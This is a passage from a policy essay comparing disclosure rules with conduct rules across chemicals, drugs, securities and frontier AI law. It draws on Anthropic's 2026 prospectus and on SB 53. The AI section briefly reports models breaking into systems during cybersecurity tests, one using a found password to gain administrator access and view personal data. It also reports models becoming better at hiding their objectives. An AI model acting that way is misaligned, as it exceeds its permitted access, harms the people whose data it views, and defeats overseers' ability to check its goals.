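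EPA noted in 2019 that several retailers had promised to stop selling the paint strippers before the law required it, after campaigners and bereaved families publicised the deaths. This is evidence for disclosure, since the information reached shops that had the power to act on it, though the promises were voluntary and a customer could still have bought the same tin elsewhere. The industry's trade association challenged the ban, complaining that small businesses also bought from these shops, but the Second Circuit upheld it in 2021.

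### The 2026 ruling

In 2020 EPA finished a wider study of 53 uses of methylene chloride and found that 47 posed an unreasonable risk to health (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). In 2024 it banned 40 of the uses and allowed the other 13 under strict controls. Fortune (2024) reported that this was only the second such rule since the 2016 reform. The first was a new ban on asbestos the month before.

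On September 15, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down EPA's methylene chloride rule. Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, gives three main reasons. EPA had judged the chemical as a whole, but the court thought the law required a separate finding for each use. The agency had also assumed without enough evidence that workers wear no protective equipment, and it had not shown why it needed limits so much lower than OSHA's. EPA had already weakened its case in May 2025, when, under a new administration, it told the court that it would no longer defend two of its earlier positions, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Reverses Stance in Defense of Ban on Most Uses of Solvent* (2025).

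The limits are easier to judge beside some actual exposures.

| Methylene chloride in air | Parts per million |
|---|---|
| EPA's 2024 limit, averaged over 8 hours | 2 |
| OSHA's limit, averaged over 8 hours | 25 |
| Threshold for disabling effects over 8 hours | 60 |
| EPA's 2024 limit, averaged over 15 minutes | 16 |
| OSHA's limit, averaged over 15 minutes | 125 |
| Inside the bathtub the day after the 2015 death | 189 |
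| EPA's high estimate for a consumer stripping paint for 4 hours | 233 |

OSHA's eight-hour limit is well below the level that disables people, so obeying it would probably prevent most sudden deaths. EPA's much lower limits also addressed long-term harm such as cancer, which is harder to measure. The death records are weak evidence in the dispute over protective equipment. None of the dead workers with records had adequate breathing equipment, which seems to support EPA's assumption. But workers without equipment are the most likely to die, so we cannot infer from their records what other workers wear.

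Writing for the campaign group Toxic-Free Future, Hitchcock (2026) complains in *Court's methylene chloride decision leaves public health in danger* that the court made EPA start over after twelve years of work. The 2019 ban on consumer paint strippers should survive because it rests on an earlier assessment. Other household products containing the solvent, such as some adhesives and degreasers, depend on labels again, and workers are again covered by OSHA's older limits.

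The ruling could affect other chemicals too. Bergeson (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, notes that EPA must support its decisions under TSCA with "substantial evidence", a stricter standard than most federal rules must meet, and cannot dismiss contrary information without a strong reason. EPA wants to narrow its reviews. Latham & Watkins' *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the agency exclude uses and exposures it considers unlikely to be dangerous, and reports that both chambers of Congress are considering changes to the law.

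EPA is also rewriting its 2024 rules on two other solvents (Bloomberg Law, *Unions Drop Lawsuit Over Solvent Rule to Focus on EPA’s Revision*, 2026; Bloomberg Law, *EPA Plans to Issue Revised Perchloroethylene Rule by Summer*, 2026). It expects to finish the perchloroethylene rule in 2027. In July it gave companies more time to meet worker-protection requirements for two chemicals (Borst, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*, 2026).

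Courts have not all ruled the same way. In May 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, told EPA to reconsider a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because it was too narrow. Beveridge & Diamond's *Ninth Circuit Directs EPA to Consider Whether DecaBDE Rule Should Extend* explains that EPA had not properly dealt with exposure through rubbish, wastewater and sewage sludge. But American review of existing chemicals is weaker at the end of 2026 than the 2016 reform led people to expect. EPA has to prove its case for each use of a chemical, and companies can keep selling the chemical in the meantime. Delay therefore keeps an existing chemical on the market, whereas it keeps a new drug off the market because the company has to wait while FDA examines its evidence.

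### The cost of waiting for approval

Delaying drug approvals can also kill people. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 amendments had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half, without making the average drug better. Later researchers found that drug discovery had also slowed in Britain, though by less, so the amendments probably explain only part of the fall.

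Suppose companies develop twenty drugs in a year. Nineteen would each save 300 lives a year, and one would kill 8,000 people before anyone withdrew it. A review that delays them all by a year and catches the bad one prevents 8,000 deaths, but 5,700 people die because of the delay. If each good drug would save 500 lives a year, the same delay leads to 9,500 deaths, and the review does more harm than good. The balance depends on how dangerous the worst products are and how long officials take. The same trade-off applies to proposals to require approval for AI models.

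Officials have a reason to approve drugs too slowly, because parents whose child is harmed by an approved drug know whom to blame, while people who die waiting for a delayed drug seldom know it existed. AIDS patients in the 1980s were an exception. They followed the research closely and protested outside FDA's headquarters. In 1992 FDA introduced a faster approval route for drugs that treat serious illnesses, which lets it approve them on early signs of benefit and require further trials afterwards.

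Restrictions on existing chemicals can create other problems. EPA acknowledged in 2019 that some substitutes for methylene chloride might catch fire more easily or expose people to other toxic chemicals. AIHA (2025), an association of workplace health specialists, reported that some laboratories subject to the 2024 rule could not switch to a safer solvent because EPA's official test methods required methylene chloride.

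### What labels still do

Approval cannot remove every hidden risk because, like disclosure, it depends on what someone has found out. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that a trial of 3,000 patients will include no cases. The FDA therefore requires companies to report serious unexpected side effects after a drug goes on sale, and can then change the label or seek the drug's withdrawal. This is a disclosure rule, but the information goes to an agency with medical staff, data from other companies and the power to act.

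A single decision to approve or ban also works badly for a product that is safe for one person and dangerous for another. Around 1980, researchers linked aspirin to Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that can kill children recovering from flu or chickenpox. American doctors reported 555 cases in 1980. Health officials publicised the link, and from 1986 aspirin packets had to carry a warning. By the mid-1990s doctors were reporting no more than two cases a year. Much of the fall came before the labels were compulsory, so publicity and doctors' advice probably caused most of it. Still, parents who heard the warning could easily buy another painkiller instead. A ban would have taken a useful drug away from adults whom it did not endanger in this way.

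## Financial products and the harm that spreads beyond investors

American law on securities (tradable investments such as shares and bonds) moved in the opposite direction from the law on medicines. State officials could at first stop a company from selling a bad investment, but Congress chose disclosure when it wrote the main federal law. Disclosure also has the best chance of working in finance, because investors have their own money at stake, many are professionals, auditors check the figures, and buyers can sue a company that misleads them.

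### Kansas and the Securities Act of 1933

In 1911 Kansas passed the first broad state law on selling securities, after its banking commissioner, Joseph Dolley, complained that swindlers were selling worthless shares to farmers. A company had to send Dolley its business plan and accounts before it sold securities in the state. He could refuse permission if he found the terms unfair or thought the investment did not promise a fair return, a power lawyers call merit review. Dolley reported that he had approved fewer than 100 of about 1,500 applicants. The legal scholars Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller later argued that he had exaggerated the amount of fraud, and that small banks backed the law because share sellers competed with them for farmers' savings.

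Many other states passed similar laws. Merit review sometimes stopped honest companies too. In December 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying Apple's first public shares because officials thought the price was too high relative to the company's earnings.

Congress followed Brandeis instead when it passed the Securities Act of 1933. A company selling shares to the public must file a long account of its business, finances and risks, and give investors a prospectus. If the filing contains an important falsehood, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. But federal officials do not judge whether the investment is good. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the AI developer filed before its first public share sale, states that the SEC has not "approved or disapproved" the shares, and that it is a crime to claim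 otherwise. Since 1996 federal law has also stopped states from applying merit review to shares listed on the main national exchanges, so a Kansas official could not have refused Anthropic's shares as Dolley refused others.

### Prices and fraud

If a few analysts read a prospectus and trade on what they learn, the price moves for everybody, so not every investor has to read it. A small group of readers can therefore protect other investors much better than the few shoppers who open a software licence can protect other shoppers.

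It is hard to show that the 1933 Act made investors better off. The economist George Stigler compared new shares from the 1920s with those sold between 1949 and 1955. After adjusting for the performance of the whole market, he concluded in 1964 that buyers had done little better under the Act. Carol Simon found a clearer benefit in 1989. Average returns had improved for young companies on the smaller exchanges, which investors had known least about, and returns in general had become less extreme.

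A better test came in 1964, when Congress extended the disclosure rules for companies on the main exchanges to large companies whose shares traded elsewhere. Michael Greenstone, Paul Oyer and Annette Vissing-Jorgensen compared the most affected companies with similar ones that already had to disclose. The affected companies' shares outperformed by 11.5% to 22.1% between the time the law was proposed and the time it took effect. Investors evidently valued the new rules, but these also covered shareholder votes and trading by insiders, so disclosure may not explain the whole difference.

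The evidence on fraud is less encouraging. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the frauds that then came to light to estimate how many normally stay hidden. They concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected, and that roughly one in ten large listed companies commits securities fraud in a given year. Fraud would probably be more common if companies did not have to publish audited accounts, but even the most heavily policed disclosures are often false.

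### Subprime securities

In 2007 many Americans with poor credit began to default on their mortgages. By March 2008 the world's largest financial institutions had lost at least $200 billion, mostly on securities backed by these "subprime" loans. In *Disclosure's Failure in the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, Schwarcz (2008) argued that the sellers of these securities had disclosed most, if not all, of the risks behind the collapse. The buyers were mainly institutions such as banks, so the sellers were disclosing these risks to experts.

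The securities were hard to understand because banks had built them in layers. A bank would move thousands of mortgages into a separate company, which sold claims on the borrowers' payments. Holders of senior claims were paid first, so holders of junior claims absorbed the first losses. Suppose a $100 million pool has $80 million of senior claims and $20 million of junior ones. If the mortgages lose 10% of their value, the senior investors lose nothing and the junior investors lose half their money.

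Banks then pooled junior claims from many deals and divided these pools in the same way. If senior claims also make up 80% of the second pool, their holders lose nothing when every set of mortgages loses 4%. But when the mortgages lose 10%, the second pool loses half its value, and its senior investors lose 37.5%. A modest error about house prices could therefore cause large losses on an apparently safe investment. Credit rating agencies, the private companies that grade debt, usually gave the senior claims on these second pools their top grade, AAA, even if none of the securities in the pool had it.

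A typical deal came with two documents of nearly 200 pages each. Schwarcz gives two reasons why institutions did not make better use of them. First, managers could see what an expert would cost but not what the expert's understanding would be worth, so hiring one seemed a poor use of money. Second, individual employees had little to gain from careful reading, because they could rely on the rating, as everyone else did, and nobody would single them out for blame if the whole market was wrong.

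Some sellers did not understand the securities either. Banks often kept part of the riskiest layer of a deal to show confidence in it. This should have made them careful, but it mainly reassured buyers, and the banks lost money too. Because they had misjudged the danger themselves, they could not have warned investors about it.

Schwarcz wrote before much of the evidence about false disclosures emerged. Tomasz Piskorski, Amit Seru and James Witkin later compared what sellers had told investors with credit records and found false information about borrowers' housing equity in 7% to 14% of loans. JPMorgan Chase agreed in 2013 to pay $13 billion to settle claims over mortgage securities, and Bank of America agreed to a larger settlement the next year. The crisis therefore resulted partly from false disclosures, as well as from investors' failure to understand accurate ones. Even accurate loan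 data would not have made a second-layer deal easy to analyse.

Schwarcz opposed banning such deals and reviving merit review. He thought bans could stop useful transactions or encourage lawyers to disguise harmful ones, and he doubted that officials on government pay would judge securities better than private analysts. He preferred to supplement disclosure with measures such as better ratings and making sellers share the losses, but admitted that these were second-best. *Information Failure* (2017) proposes the more direct remedy of having regulators make the securities themselves more standard. It argues that hundreds of facts about each loan are useless to investors who do not know how those facts interact. Such a rule would regulate conduct in order to make disclosure work.

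### When nobody gains by avoiding the risk

Schwarcz (2008) argued in *Systemic Risk* that disclosure would do little to prevent a financial collapse even if everyone understood the information disclosed. Each firm keeps the profit from a risky position, while the cost of a collapse falls on other firms and on people who lose their jobs. He compared this to a tragedy of the commons, in which each farmer gains by adding cows to a shared pasture until overgrazing ruins it.

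Suppose ten banks can each make an extra $50 million from a risky strategy. Every bank that adopts it raises the chance of a collapse by one percentage point. A collapse would cost each bank $1 billion and everybody else $30 billion.

| | One bank adopts the strategy | All ten adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Extra profit per adopting bank | $50 million | $50 million |
| Added chance of collapse | 1% | 10% |
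| Expected loss per bank | $10 million | $100 million |
| Net result per adopting bank | +$40 million | −$50 million |
| Expected loss to banks and public together | $400 million | $4 billion |

Every bank would be better off if they all refused, but a bank that refuses alone gives up $50 million to save $10 million. A law requiring each bank to publish its position would not change the figures in the table, even if all the banks read and believed the reports. Each bank would still have the same reason to go ahead.

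An agreement among the banks would solve this version of the problem, but not one in which the strategy earned each bank $120 million. Each bank would then come out $20 million ahead even if all ten adopted it, so they would have no reason to agree to stop. The strategy would earn them $1.2 billion in total but create an expected loss of $4 billion, most of it to outsiders. Schwarcz makes the same point about collective action and adds that firms tend to discount a collapse because it is so rare.

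These two failures need different remedies. A clearer prospectus might help investors avoid a bad mortgage security, because they can refuse to buy it once they understand it. But a person who learns that the financial system is fragile can protect only her own money. She may do so by withdrawing her deposit early, and if enough people do the same, they cause a bank run.

A bank's lenders are the people most likely to restrain it, because they lose money if it fails and can charge a reckless bank higher interest. American regulators have relied on this restraint, known as market discipline, since the late 1980s. Min (2015) notes in *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline* that it did not prevent the build-up of risk before the financial crisis, yet policymakers relied on it more afterwards. Even a perfectly informed lender would charge only for her own expected loss, not for the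 jobs that might be lost if the bank failed.

*Identifying and Managing Systemic Risk* observes that Congress also put great faith in disclosure when it wrote the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010. The best case for disclosure comes from the financial crisis. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published the results of stress tests on the 19 largest American bank groups, which showed that ten needed about $75 billion more capital between them. Confidence improved, even though publishing bad news about banks could have started a panic. The disclosure helped by showing investors which banks were weak, but the government had also told those banks to raise the money and promised to supply it if they could not.

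Disclosure to officials is useful for the same reason. Large American hedge funds have had to file confidential reports since 2012 so that regulators can look for dangers that no single investor sees. The regulators still need power to act on what they find. Banks have long had to keep minimum amounts of capital and limit how much they lend to any one customer, and governments tightened the capital rules after the crisis. *Perspectives on Regulating Systemic Risk* explains that some legal pressure is needed because firms run for their shareholders will take profitable risks regardless of the harm to others, unless the law forbids the harm or makes the firms pay for it.

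### Limits on mortgages and leveraged bets

Before the crisis, a mortgage lender could disclose the terms of a loan, sell it within weeks and lose little if the borrower defaulted. The standard disclosures for adjustable-rate loans also misled borrowers about their future monthly payments. Under Dodd-Frank rules in force since January 2014, a lender must make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that the borrower can repay, based on verified records of income, debts and other circumstances. A borrower facing foreclosure can use a breach of this duty as a defence. Lenders get legal protection if they avoid features such as payments so low that the debt grows.

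Better lending also helps people other than the borrower. John Campbell, Stefano Giglio and Parag Pathak found that a foreclosure lowers the price of a house very near it by about 1%. But the rules also restrict credit. Anthony DeFusco, Stephanie Johnson and John Mondragon studied large mortgages that lost the legal protection because the borrower's debts were high relative to income. The rules eliminated 15% of these loans and slightly raised interest rates on the rest. The researchers estimated that the same limit would have reduced defaults only slightly during the crisis. Some of the people refused a loan would presumably have repaid it.

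European regulators moved from warning about contracts for difference (CFDs) to limiting them. A CFD is a bet on the price of something the customer does not own, such as a currency. Brokers let customers bet far more than they had deposited. At 200 to 1, a €100 deposit controls a €20,000 position, and a price fall of half a per cent wipes out the deposit. National regulators had published warnings about CFDs for years, but they found that 74% to 89% of retail accounts lost money. Average losses ranged from €1,600 to €29,000 per client.

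In 2018 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) capped such borrowing for retail customers at ratios between 30 to 1 for major currencies and 2 to 1 for cryptocurrencies. Customers could no longer lose more than they had in their account. ESMA also banned selling retail customers binary options, which pay a fixed sum if a price is above a certain level at a certain time; otherwise the customer loses the stake. National regulators later made similar rules permanent.

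ESMA also kept a disclosure rule that requires each CFD broker to show what percentage of its retail accounts lose money. This is about as good as a warning can be, since it is short, specific and visible before the customer signs up. Yet brokers have continued to attract customers even though they commonly report that around three-quarters of accounts lose money. The cap, by contrast, limits the size of the bet. After Australia introduced similar limits in 2021, its regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), reported that retail clients' net losses fell by 91%, from an average of $372 million a quarter to $33 million. That may overstate the effect, because markets had been unusually volatile beforehand and some customers may have moved to foreign brokers.

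ASIC and the Dutch markets regulator had already argued in a 2019 report, *Disclosure: Why It Shouldn't Be the Default*, that disclosure cannot make a complicated product simple, that it competes for attention with the firm's own marketing, and that the same notice affects different people differently. For example, Dutch lenders had to warn in advertisements that borrowing money costs money. Research found that people noticed the warning, but it had no measurable effect on their behaviour. The regulators still wanted firms to disclose, but they objected to making customers responsible for avoiding products that firms had designed to be difficult to judge. The payday-loan experiment gives some reason to keep trying better disclosure designs.

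ESMA's product ban resembles Dolley's power in Kansas, since in both cases an official decides that an investment is too poor to sell even to someone who understands the risk. Dolley had to examine every company, whereas ESMA acted on loss records for a whole class of products.

### A prospectus for AI

Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, propose governing AI through the securities laws. They argue that the important risks come from companies competing for profit, so investors and the public need the kind of information that listed companies publish. They would also require large private AI companies to report. The SEC would define which AI incidents investors need to hear about, including system failures and significant changes to safety guardrails. Companies would report these promptly and explain each year how they handle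 AI risks, and the SEC would prosecute false claims.

This proposal benefits from existing penalties for lying and from investors, auditors and journalists who know how to use securities filings. The mine-safety filings show that a report addressed to investors can protect people who own no shares. But mining companies reported breaches that inspectors had already found, whereas Strauss and O'Reilly mostly leave it to the company to notice an AI incident and judge its importance.

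They would also make companies report what is "material", which in securities law means what a reasonable investor would probably consider important. This can exclude serious harm to other people. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). If one of its models caused $50 million of damage to strangers, the damage would equal about 0.3% of that revenue. Investors might care because lawsuits or bad publicity could follow, but less so if nobody could trace the damage to the company.

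### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's filing of October 26, 2026 shows how much a securities prospectus can reveal about danger to the public. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that the filing's risk section takes up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing. The section is about 69,800 words long, more than four times the 15,600 words that Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, gives for the one Meta wrote before going public.

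Much of Anthropic's risk disclosure concerns people who will never own its shares. According to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026), the company wrote that its most capable models could help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons, and admitted that its safeguards "are incomplete". Anthropic also reported that four of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then viewed someone's personal information. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, highlights two less obvious admissions: Anthropic may become less able to measure whether its models behave as intended, because they have become better at hiding their objectives, and the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophe.

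This information is useful to the public, but the law requires disclosure about harm to the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic counts harms to other people only as possible costs to itself and does not estimate what those people might lose. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and impersonally. In the main passage, Anthropic says that "concerns have been raised" inside and outside the company, but gives no probability. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%.

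An investor who believes that figure still has little reason to act on it. A catastrophe would kill her whether or not she owned the shares, so refusing to buy them would not save her. The shares would also be useless to her once she was dead, so it makes sense for her to value them as if the catastrophe will not happen. Schwarcz's argument about banks applies here in an extreme form, because selling does not reduce the risk even if the investor understands it perfectly.

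Investors seem to have reasoned roughly this way before the sale. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), an analyst at the rating agency S&P said that the end of civilisation does not usually come up in meetings. Another analyst thought such warnings might even help AI companies, because governments and businesses would have to spend more on AI to defend themselves. An investor worried more about an ordinary failure such as CrowdStrike's faulty update, which hurt that company's shares. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each in November, and they closed 17% higher on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). The warnings did not stop the company from raising about $81 billion, but this does not prove that investors ignored them, since the price might have been higher without them.

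Shareholders who want more caution cannot easily vote for it. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and Anthropic warns that other shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors or managers, as Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports. A trust that holds no financial stake in the company is meant to protect its public mission. But the trust can choose only three of the seven directors alone, and to appoint a fourth it needs the agreement of a committee that the founders are expected to control (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

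Large index funds have more reason than most shareholders to care about harm to outsiders, because they own part of nearly every listed company and would lose heavily if one AI developer damaged the whole economy. A fund could ask Anthropic's managers about this risk. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by Ortutay, expects such questions to produce much more information now that the company is public. But a fund cannot outvote the founders, and many harms to individuals would never affect share prices.

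Chakravorti wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms its products impose on everyone else. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, Anthropic must already balance shareholders' interests against those of people affected by its conduct, and it must report to shareholders on how it has served those people. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, so a bystander harmed by one of Anthropic's models could read the new document but could not use that law to make the company act on it.

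## What frontier AI laws require developers to disclose

A prospectus must describe a danger to the public only if that danger could cost the company money. Since January 2026, however, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required AI developers to report on the risk of catastrophic harm to the public. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. All three laws mainly require disclosure. California chose this approach only after its governor vetoed a bill that would have regulated what developers do.

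### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the rejected bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators voting on the later bill, lists SB 1047's requirements. Before training a model, the developer would have needed protection against cyberattacks and a way to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm, such as mass casualties, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. If a model did cause harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train it.

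These were fairly loose conduct rules because the bill did not specify how much risk was unreasonable. Developers would have judged that first, followed by auditors, the attorney general and the courts.

Eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening to oppose the bill, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected mainly that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also thought the bill wasn't based on evidence about how AI was developing. He asked a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley to supply that evidence.

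Because developers know more about their models than anyone else, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended that the state make them disclose what they know and give outsiders ways to check it. The report summed up this approach as "trust but verify". Its cautionary example was the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer.

Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these recommendations in July 2025, as he explains in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Legislators then narrowed the bill by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and making developers' assessments of unreleased models confidential instead of public. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the technology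 industry had lobbied for a weaker bill. Anthropic supported the final version, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 applies equally to SB 53, which he signed. SB 53 has the same computing threshold, and its full duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, although his own experts had cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The bills differ mainly in what they require covered developers to do.

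### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not qualify, because the damage must come from a single incident. The full text is in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

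| What a large developer must do | Recipient | What SB 53 lets the recipient do |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | The public | Read it and complain to the attorney general |
| Publish a transparency report by the time a model comes out | The public | Read it, but not delay the release |
| Summarise its assessments of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Read the summaries in confidence |
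| Report critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Review the reports and pass them to other officials |
| Avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | The public and officials | The attorney general can sue |

SB 53 requires the framework to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a capability is dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. But the developer only has to describe its approach to each subject. It could set its threshold for danger very high, publish it and comply with the law. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that no California law sets a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

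A smaller frontier developer need only include basic facts in the transparency report, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can publish the report at the same time as they release the model. If an assessment found a serious danger, the developer could publish the finding and still release the model, unless its own framework ruled that out.

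Developers must report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone, to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The office must review each developer's report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027 it must also produce a yearly summary that does not name companies, so customers and investors will not be able to use it to tell careful developers from careless ones. The act does not let the office order a developer to repair or withdraw a model.

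SB 53's ban on false statements fills a gap in consumer law. Under the FTC's deception test, a claim must be likely to affect a consumer's choice. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk even if they were unlikely to affect that choice. It exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

Only the attorney general can sue under these provisions, and only large developers can be sued, for at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A lawsuit would still bring bad publicity and force the company to hand over documents, which may worry it more than the fine.

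### Binding developers to their own promises

SB 53 contains one rule about conduct, and each developer decides what it requires. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer violates it. Before 2026, a developer that abandoned a voluntary safety commitment risked little more than embarrassment, unless the commitment had misled customers or investors.

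Holding developers to their own promises rewards vague ones. A developer that promises outside testers four weeks with every new model and gives them three has broken the law, while one that promises to involve them "where appropriate" and gives them no time has probably complied. A developer can also weaken an existing promise. It then has 30 days to publish the new framework with a justification, so the public may learn of the change after the company has acted on it.

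The instructions on a pesticide label also bind the user, but EPA must approve the label first. No official approves a developer's framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to find out whether a developer is following its framework and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

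Anthropic argued for this arrangement in a letter that the Assembly committee reprinted. It said that as models become more powerful, competition may tempt developers to cut back their safety work and say less about it, and that a law binding them all would reduce that temptation. The ten banks face a similar problem, since each loses by being careful alone. SB 53 solves only part of the problem, because a developer's rivals must now publish something but can still promise very little.

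### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025, forbidding developers to release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators amend it. The amendments replaced much of the text, including this ban, with wording close to California's, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

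Illinois's SB 315 follows the same model but also requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. This is the first such requirement in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Audits should make it harder for developers to break their promises unnoticed, but they do not set a minimum level of safety.

The European Union's AI Act does regulate conduct. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks (large-scale harm to public health, safety or society) and to protect the models adequately against theft and attack. A model is presumed to pose such risks above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Under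 its safety chapter, a developer must decide in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, and must not go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model that it judges to exceed that level. A company that does not sign the code, such as Meta, must show compliance in some other way.

European developers' reports go mainly to the Commission's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary. But the Commission has far more power than California's Office of Emergency Services. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover ($1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or recall a model.

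| | Developer must follow its own framework | Requires an outside check | Forbids releasing a model that is too risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Annual audit | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
| California SB 53 | Yes | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | No | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes | Annual audit from 2028 | No |
| EU Code, safety chapter | Yes | Outside evaluation in most cases | Yes, above a level the developer sets |

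Even the European limit starts with the developer's own view of acceptable risk. The Commission can challenge that view because the AI Act requires developers to reduce risk, whereas California's law has no such requirement for the attorney general to enforce.

### The case for gathering evidence first

The best argument for the American laws is that nobody yet knows enough to write good safety standards for frontier AI. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Under SB 53, developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, which legislators can then use to write better rules.

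Legislators chose a computing threshold of 10^26 operations to identify dangerous models, but training methods keep improving, and a later model may be just as dangerous with less computing. SB 53 therefore requires the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year. Every clause of a detailed safety standard could go out of date in the same way. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes this case for all three state laws, calling mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

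In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating the companies that spend the most on frontier AI rather than regulating individual models, partly because technical thresholds become outdated quickly. Companies would then report how they manage risk in general, including risk from models they have not released.

The Carnegie report does not present disclosure as sufficient, and predicts that California will also need better evaluation, fuller incident reports and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over designing their successors. Some contributors now have a stake in whether disclosure is enough. Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the report, has joined OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services. Developers benefit from a system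 that lets them set their own safety standards while evidence is gathered, though the contributors' new jobs do not make the report's argument wrong.

The argument also depends on whether the reports contain evidence that anyone can use. Stanford Law School's critique of January 2026 doubts this, because SB 53 asks developers to describe what they do without proving that it works. The law does not define an adequate risk assessment or require any particular test. The critique concludes that a law of this kind would not have prevented the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, but would have made it look as if someone was in charge. (It is wrong on one point, that no existing model had reached the computing threshold. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was well above it.)

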